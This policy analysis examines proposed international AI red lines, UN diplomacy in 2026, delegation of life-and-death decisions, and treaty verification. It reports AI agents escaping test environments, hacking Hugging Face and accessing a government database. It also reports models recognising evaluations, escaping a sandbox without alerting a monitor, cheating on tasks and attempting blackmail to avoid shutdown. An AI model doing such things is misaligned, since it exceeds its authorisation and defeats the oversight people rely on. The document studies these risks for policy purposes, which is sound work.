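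This research weakens the claim that the public would always condemn a machine for choosing who dies. It does not contradict *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, in which Bigman and Gray asked who should make such decisions. The robot in the mine already controlled the switch, and someone could approve of its choice but object to whoever gave it that control. In the story, killing one miner is also certain to save four, whereas a real robot's prediction could be wrong. Public tolerance of such a choice is therefore a poor reason to permit it. A country could forbid machines to sacrifice anyone and still let them diagnose patients and drive cars.

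### A ban with exceptions for proven benefit

A middle position would ban delegation by default and allow it for a particular task once someone had proved that it saved lives. This would be a licensing scheme, not a red line in the campaign's sense. It would be stricter than the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to meet safety standards but does not require proof that they do better than people.

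Utah has tried something similar for a less dangerous decision. Doctronic is a company whose AI agent renews prescriptions. In January 2026, the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The agreement covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the agent may renew only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time.

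Doctors check the agent's work at first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also a weak measure of safety, because it does not show who was right in the other 9 per cent of those cases or whether any patient came to harm.

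The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without a doctor's oversight put patients at risk, because medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that other critics would permit autonomous AI only in narrow, low-risk tasks. Starting there is sensible, but such tasks offer few lives to save. The argument for delegation is strongest where errors are often fatal, and there the evidence would have to be much stronger than Utah's. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. If they found no fatal error among 250 independent decisions, they could rule out only fatal error rates above about 1.2 per cent.

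Regulators could require a sequence of tests instead. The program would first run silently alongside doctors, as Google's software did in London, and then take part in a randomised trial against ordinary care. Sullivan wants researchers to set the acceptable results in advance, including for each group of patients, and to state what will happen if the program falls short. Approval would lapse if the developer changed the program substantially, and a named person would have the power to suspend it.

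Many medical trials test only whether AI is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than ordinary care by more than a chosen margin. In MASAI that margin was 20 per cent for interval cancers. Such a margin may be reasonable for an assistant that saves doctors' time, but a trial that meets it cannot support an exception justified solely by the claim that delegation saves lives. For that, regulators would need evidence of fewer deaths, or of improvement in a measure that reliably predicts deaths.

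Under such a scheme, patients may die while a good program waits for approval, and companies would press for wider exceptions once the first ones existed. A regulator could reduce the delay by giving early, temporary approval where ordinary care is very poor. An international version would have to let the comparison vary between countries, because a program that adds nothing in a hospital full of specialists could save many lives in a district that has none. Researchers have already tested eye-screening software in Zambia.

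## What states have said and agreed at the United Nations

By early December 2026, states had not agreed on any set of AI red lines, either in a treaty or in a political declaration, but they were talking about AI far more than before. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

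### From New York to Geneva

The United States rejected international control of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025, two days after Ressa announced the Global Call. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's adviser on science and technology, told the meeting, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The next day, the General Assembly opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a debate that covered economic, social and scientific questions but not military ones (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

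The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Shortly before the meeting, the new Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report at a briefing, and the United Nations has published the transcript. Both Panel co-chairs have ties to the campaign, since Ressa announced the call and Yoshua Bengio signed it. But the Panel's mandate requires its reports to be non-prescriptive, so they can describe a danger but can't call for a ban.

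The campaign had hoped that the Dialogue would record a list of red lines, but the Geneva meeting produced no agreed list. The format made one unlikely, because governments do not negotiate a joint text at the meeting and the two co-chairs only summarise the discussion. They can note that some delegations favour red lines, but their summary does not commit any government to them. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

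### The Hugging Face breach

Later debates took place against the background of an accident in July 2026. A swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Scientific Panel described the incident in a brief on the risks of AI agents, published as the General Assembly opened in September.

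The breach gave diplomats a real example of AI acting outside human control, which they had mostly known from forecasts and laboratory tests. It strengthened the argument for red lines on AI behaviour, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without approval, but added little to the argument against delegating decisions to AI, because nobody had delegated the decision to attack Hugging Face to the agents.

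### An appeal from the UN's human rights chief

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closest to repeating the campaign's request. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Türk asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what the technology must never do.

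Türk said the threats to human rights were "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" and that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies concerned. He also wrote to states and companies, and wanted his office to deal with the companies directly.

In his clearest example, AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. This is a demanding behaviour line. As Stanciuc notes, more than one laboratory has published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail, so a strict ban could affect models that companies already sell. The example leaves open what a developer must do once a model has crossed the line, for example whether it must delete the model or only keep it off the market until a new version passes the tests.

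Türk's choice of countries makes sense for frontier AI, since few states can build it or make the chips it needs. The same group would be wrong for a rule on delegating life-and-death decisions to software. Almost every country has hospitals and police forces that could buy such software, and most of these countries produce little of it.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Two weeks later, on 21 September, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Finnish president's website lists 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) is on the list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("appeal to strengthen control of AI") noted the absence of France, which convened a Security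 Council meeting on the same subject two days later.

Most of the signatories lead middle powers, countries with some diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer. These countries face risks from models they did not build and often cannot inspect. The signatories' text refers to recent cases of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". On 23 September one of the signatories, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

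Such risks explain why the signatories ask for three things:

- Companies should have to test their models before release, and qualified outsiders should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

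The call contains no red lines. Mandatory testing would keep untested models off the market, but the signatories do not specify what result would stop a release. Their thresholds are also weaker than those in company safety policies, because crossing one would lead to a meeting of states rather than required safeguards. The proposed institution could matter more in the long run because it could later define limits, but the signatories have so far committed only to exploring it.

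### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its September presidency of the Council to convene a meeting on frontier AI, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. To justify the meeting, France had to present AI as a threat to international peace. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. That argument would probably not cover civilian uses such as a program that assigns hospital beds.

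#### What the experts and companies proposed

Bengio and three company executives addressed the Council first. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

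Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "meaningful human control". He argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Russell made a similar proposal, but he wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe. Altman also said that people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making, but that is too vague to settle whether a hospital may let software choose a patient.

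Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with a way for states to verify commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. A new agreement would therefore add little unless it also imposed duties on AI developers, for example to prevent their models from helping terrorists.

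After the attack on his company, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned against narratives based on fear and asked for more openness, including a duty to share full records of what AI agents do. He sees the main danger as an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Prohibitions could make that asymmetry worse if they restricted open models while the largest companies kept stronger ones for themselves.

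#### Why the United States objects

Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told the General Assembly much the same that month.

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the administration's stated reasons to its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which criticised international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and warned of growing Chinese influence over international bodies. The administration would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American technology.

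Most of these objections are about who writes the rules, and they apply less to a narrow prohibition than to a permanent institution with wide powers. Whether the complaint about burdens holds depends on what a rule forbids. A ban on designing pathogens would cost American companies very little, while a ban on delegating medical decisions could shut them out of a market.

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he was open to working with other countries on particular security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). The US might therefore be more likely to accept a prohibition if a few governments negotiated it directly, without creating a UN body to administer it.

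#### Why China favours the United Nations

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for unity and cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as support for shared global governance. China also has a practical interest in such governance. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China is courting other countries with open-source AI. Each of those countries has a vote in the General Assembly. UN rules would also give China more say than standards set by American companies would.

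But China's support for governance through the UN may not extend to red lines. Fu's reported remarks included no prohibition, and China signed neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor the declaration that France organised in November. The emphasis on development also suggests China would resist rules that slowed the spread of AI in poorer countries, where Chinese models compete with American ones.

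The other permanent members were divided too. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and responses to security risks"), report that France's Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary argued that countries needed regulation to gain the full benefits of AI. Russia's representative accepted that humans must control AI, but insisted that each state should set its own controls and that governments should conduct international talks by consensus.

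The meeting was a briefing, at which members state their positions without voting on a text. Direct talks between the United States and China may have achieved more. President Xi Jinping arrived in the United States the same day, and the two governments held a dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal is evidence that the two rivals can agree when both fear the same accident, but it is far from a shared prohibition, because governments can exchange warnings about an incident without giving up any use of AI.

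### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), differs from the September call mainly in that companies also signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

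The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models that addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also commit to reporting and early-warning systems for serious incidents. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

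One commitment resembles the campaign's termination principle. Developers promise to be able to shut down any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or only their own staff use it. This excludes copies of open models that other people run. For those models, the signatories only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards. No clause specifies when a company must shut a model down.

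The rest of the declaration has similar gaps. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which has little effect in a country that has set none. They agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing information about incidents. The text does not forbid any use of AI or any type of system.

CeSIA, one of the three organisations behind the Global Call, said that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French group Pause IA went further than other critics and called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty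 that would stop the race to develop AI (Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*).

CeSIA's criticism is fair, because a test result changes nothing if nobody has agreed which result is unacceptable. Still, a government that wants to ban a capability needs a reliable way to detect it, so common tests could be a first step towards red lines on AI behaviour. They would be much less useful for a ban on delegating life-and-death decisions to AI. Tests can show how accurately a model ranks patients, but an inspector has to visit the hospital to learn whether a doctor makes the choice.

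Weak wording also helped the Paris text gain signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted it, though neither signed the Global Call as an organisation. The text calls on them to test, disclose and prepare, but does not limit what they can build.

### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He argued that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He also wanted countries to report serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral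 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

As a first step, Guterres suggested that countries agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His one-year timeline, counted from November 2026, ends well after the campaign's deadline. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the schedule.

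The summit also showed why many poorer countries do not put prohibitions first. A government still trying to get useful medical software for its clinics may see little point in debating when to forbid it. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give more countries basic computing power. The Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South.

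Guterres made his statement on life-and-death decisions to the Security Council the next day. His examples were military: algorithms that help select targets, and the possible use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons. He insisted that only humans may decide to use such weapons. But he also warned that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring" and that AI must not become an alibi for escaping accountability (Xinhua). That line would blur, for example, if a police force bought targeting software from a military supplier, and the principle would apply there too. However, Guterres did not ask for a civilian rule, and his proposed framework is about managing risks.

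The table compares these texts and statements with the campaign's letter.

| Text or statement | Who supports it | Does it prohibit anything? | Does it cover civilian life-and-death decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Over 300 individuals and 90 organisations | It asks for prohibitions but sets none | No |
| Türk's speech, 7 September | The UN's human rights chief | It asks for prohibitions and suggests one | Not specifically |
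| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | Politicians from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | No | No |
| Guterres's speech, 24 November | The UN Secretary-General | It asks for human control over killing in war and over nuclear weapons | In principle, but the examples are military |

Neither group of governments accepted the campaign letter's basic idea of absolute limits. This difference matters more than their failure to supply a finished list of red lines, since the letter sets no specific ones either. In 2026 the people at the UN who asked for absolute limits were mostly officials, experts and company executives, none of whom can commit a state.

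### The weapons talks and the consensus rule

States have also failed to agree on a treaty in the one forum where they have spent years discussing a rule about machines and killing. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Support for action is broad. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on these weapons. But the talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate, and on 24 November Guterres again urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty.

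Talks on civilian red lines need not be blocked in the same way, because no rule requires states to negotiate them by consensus. The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A group of willing states can also negotiate a treaty on their own. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, after the parties to the same weapons convention could not agree on a complete ban. But if states accept Russia's demand for consensus on AI, a single government could block a prohibition that almost all others support.

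Even if a majority votes for a treaty, governments that oppose it can refuse to join. This could make red lines on frontier AI ineffective, because a ban on self-replicating systems that left out the United States and China would not bind most of the companies able to build them.

A treaty among willing states suits a ban on delegating civilian life-and-death decisions better than it suits most of the campaign's examples. If thirty countries barred police robots from firing on their own, or insurers from letting software refuse life-saving care, their people would be protected whatever the United States and China did. A rival would gain no military or economic lead by letting software refuse care to its own citizens. But the treaty is also less necessary, because a country that wants such protection can pass a law like California's SB 1120 without waiting for anyone else.

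## Whether a prohibition could be verified and enforced

A law such as California's SB 1120 works only if a regulator can check whether insurers obey it. A treaty is harder to uphold, because each government also wants evidence that the others are complying. In arms control, outsiders have usually relied on physical measurement to verify compliance. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but not its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which recounts this case, argues that no comparable method can detect potential harm from an AI system before it happens.

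Some AI red lines are easier to verify than others. Inspectors can count computer chips much as they once counted missiles. It is harder to check how a model will behave, or whether doctors made a decision themselves.

### Records of who decided

Suppose a treaty forbade hospitals to let software assign the last intensive-care bed. An inspector would first check whether the software could assign the bed without anyone's approval. If it could, and the hospital's logs showed that it had, the violation would be clear. If a doctor had to approve each assignment, the inspector would need to know whether the doctor had made the decision or only clicked "approve". The logs would have to record who approved the assignment, what information they opened, how long they took and, ideally, which patient they would have chosen, entered before they saw the software's choice.

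The override rate, meaning how often doctors reject the program's recommendation, is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose doctors at two hospitals each override 2 per cent of recommendations. An inspector then plants 50 faulty recommendations at each hospital, much as airports add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. Doctors at the first hospital catch 30 of them, and doctors at the second catch three. Despite the identical override rates, only the doctors at the first hospital seem to have been examining the cases.

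Some violations would not appear even in good logs. UnitedHealth's managers reportedly set staff a target of staying within 1 per cent of the algorithm's projection. A record of individual decisions would not show that target, so an inspector would have to read internal messages and interview staff to find it. If a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital's system has no record of it.

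There are also too many hospitals for an international body to visit. National regulators would have to do most of the inspections, and other governments could realistically check only whether those regulators were doing them. A ban on police robots that fire by themselves would be easier to verify, because there would be few such robots and a death caused by police usually leads to an investigation.

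### Tests of what a model does

To verify a red line on AI behaviour, inspectors would test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. For a red line against unauthorised self-copying, they might give an agent a long task and access to its own weights, then see whether it copied them. After release, they would need access to records of what the agent did for real users. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues add a third stage, investigating incidents, in *Loss of Oversight*.

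Tests before release can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they can't easily show that it lacks one. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on information from Anthropic. A treaty that required developers to prove that a model lacks a capability would therefore require proof that one of the leading testers could not obtain by testing alone.

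Some testers also get far less time with models before release than they used to, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). And a test at release can come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during safety testing, before any release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, warns that risks now emerge during development.

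#### Models that recognise tests

Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. On 2 December 2026 AISI published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("Has AI learned 'mental arithmetic', and can it evade monitoring?") gives the main figures:

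- In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs.
- AISI asked models to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitoring program could see their actions but not their written reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.
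- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

The sandbox figure comes from AISI's test of a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to attempt the escape in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The mathematics result matters because many monitors read a model's working, and they have less to read if the model can do hard tasks without writing it out.

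The 96 per cent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. It adds that the company said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

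Other experiments suggest that models can behave either better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a false description shifted them the opposite way from a true one.

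By contrast, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Its result is compatible with the earlier one, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

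Some Chinese models can also detect safety tests, as American models can. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

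A treaty should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one. A developer whose model attacked someone in a test might argue that the model knew the victim was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators not to accept that excuse, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. A pass shows only that the model behaved well in a situation it may have recognised as a test. A treaty that let companies release any model that passed a fixed set of tests would therefore reward models that are good at recognising tests.

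Inspectors could partly correct for this by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. But companies would then have to share those records with foreigners, which raises privacy and trade-secret problems that ordinary testing avoids.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

A red line on development would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows several methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Tamper-evident cameras would show whether anyone moved or altered chips, and inspectors would check a building's design for hidden rooms. Suppliers' records could help reveal undeclared data centres. *Mechanisms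 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds jointly monitored entrances, which it describes as feasible within two years.

Inspectors must know where the chips are and whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. They would miss a developer who spread training across many small clusters, a technique that is improving. Checks on specialised chips would fail if thousands of ordinary consumer devices could do the training. Research is even harder to observe, since a better training method can be an idea in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research.

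None of this would help enforce a ban on delegating life-and-death decisions, because most software that ranks patients could run without a data centre, as the pneumonia program of the 1990s did.

### Who would enforce a treaty

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes enforcement at three levels. A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so that companies could not avoid them by moving to a more lenient country. National governments would turn the treaty into law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on the IAEA would develop common auditing methods and check compliance independently. According to the campaign, the existing network of national AI safety and security institutes could help with this.

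The division of labour is sensible, but the campaign does not settle what happens when a powerful state refuses to comply, which is the hardest part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything by itself. The national institutes are also an awkward choice of inspector. AISI, for example, states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

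The same paper discusses a less ambitious model that needs no formal treaty, the Financial Action Task Force. Its members adopt common standards against money laundering and review how well each member applies them. This model would suit a ban on delegated decisions better than a body like the IAEA would, because foreign reviewers could examine a country's health regulator without inspecting its hospitals.

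#### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. One of the fullest drafts in the research literature comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Their main provisions are:

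- **Training:** a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and compulsory approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- **Chips:** no cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- **Inspection:** continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, and challenge inspections of suspected sites. Governments would also use satellites, power consumption, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.
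- **Sanctions:** export controls on chips for countries outside the agreement, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions against anyone developing superintelligence. If these failed, states could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which leaves room for sabotage or force.

The limit on chips is well chosen for the ban on large training runs. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, a hidden cluster would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about two weeks, so developers could evade the monitoring of medium-sized runs much more easily than the ban.

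Better algorithms would weaken the ban as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 81 times less, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which the hidden cluster could perform in under three weeks. They therefore want to restrict research on AI algorithms too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track, but many of those people would find the tracking intolerably intrusive.

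The arrangements for challenge inspections look weak. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection, and its decisions to act require consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, as the draft explicitly permits.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages. The draft also does not restrict delegating life-and-death decisions to AI. It protects narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and a hospital could keep using any existing model to rank its patients.

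### The treaties the campaign cites

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the campaign's best example of a verifiable prohibition. Inspectors from its permanent organisation in The Hague watched states destroy their declared stockpiles and still visit chemical plants. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

Countries may not declare everything they have. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. This rule is much stronger than the one in the superintelligence draft. Yet no party used it in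 the convention's first 25 years, partly because it is embarrassing to make an accusation that inspectors then fail to confirm.

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked because stockpiles were bulky, most armies had come to see the weapons as of little use, and the chemical industry accepted inspections. Data centres are also bulky, so a red line on AI development would have the first of these advantages. But a stolen or hidden copy of a model fits on a few disks, and no government or large company thinks frontier AI is of little use.

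#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted to the programme in 1992.

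Governments later tried to add a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against the protocol for fear of losing trade secrets. AI companies have the same fear. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and having inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering, without looking at what the company uses them for.

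Red lines on model behaviour resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the same model can defend a network or attack it, so an inspector learns little from the equipment alone. The Soviet Union's violation of the biological convention shows the risk of agreeing to such a red line without any means of checking compliance, especially where a state believes that cheating would give it a military advantage.

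#### Landmines

More than 160 states have joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and have destroyed over 55 million mines. They report on their own progress, and campaigners publish an independent survey each year. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines.

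The treaty succeeded where governments decided that mines did them more harm than good, and it lost members when a neighbour made mines seem necessary again. A red line on frontier AI would face the same pressure if one side suspected the other of pulling ahead. A ban on letting software refuse life-saving care would not face that pressure, because breaking it gives a country no advantage over a rival. A government would be more likely to leave such a ban to save money, for instance if it could no longer afford enough doctors.

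#### Human cloning

The campaign overstates the effect of the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 when it credits the declaration with establishing "a crucial global norm". Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child, and France and Germany had proposed a binding treaty against it. The United States, the Holy See and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. Negotiators could not agree, and the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued to permit cloning for medical research.

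Nobody is known to have cloned a child since, but national laws and the high failure rate of cloning in animals probably explain this better than the declaration. By insisting on a wider prohibition, its supporters had lost a narrow one that was achievable. Campaigners against delegation could make the same mistake by insisting on a broad ban that includes triage and organ allocation, when many more governments might accept a ban on police robots that decide to kill.

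### Norms without inspectors

A prohibition that nobody can fully verify may still change behaviour. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war without providing for inspections, yet armies have rarely used it. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapon's usefulness do not fully explain this restraint, and that stigma also contributed. Stigma can also influence states outside a treaty. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024.

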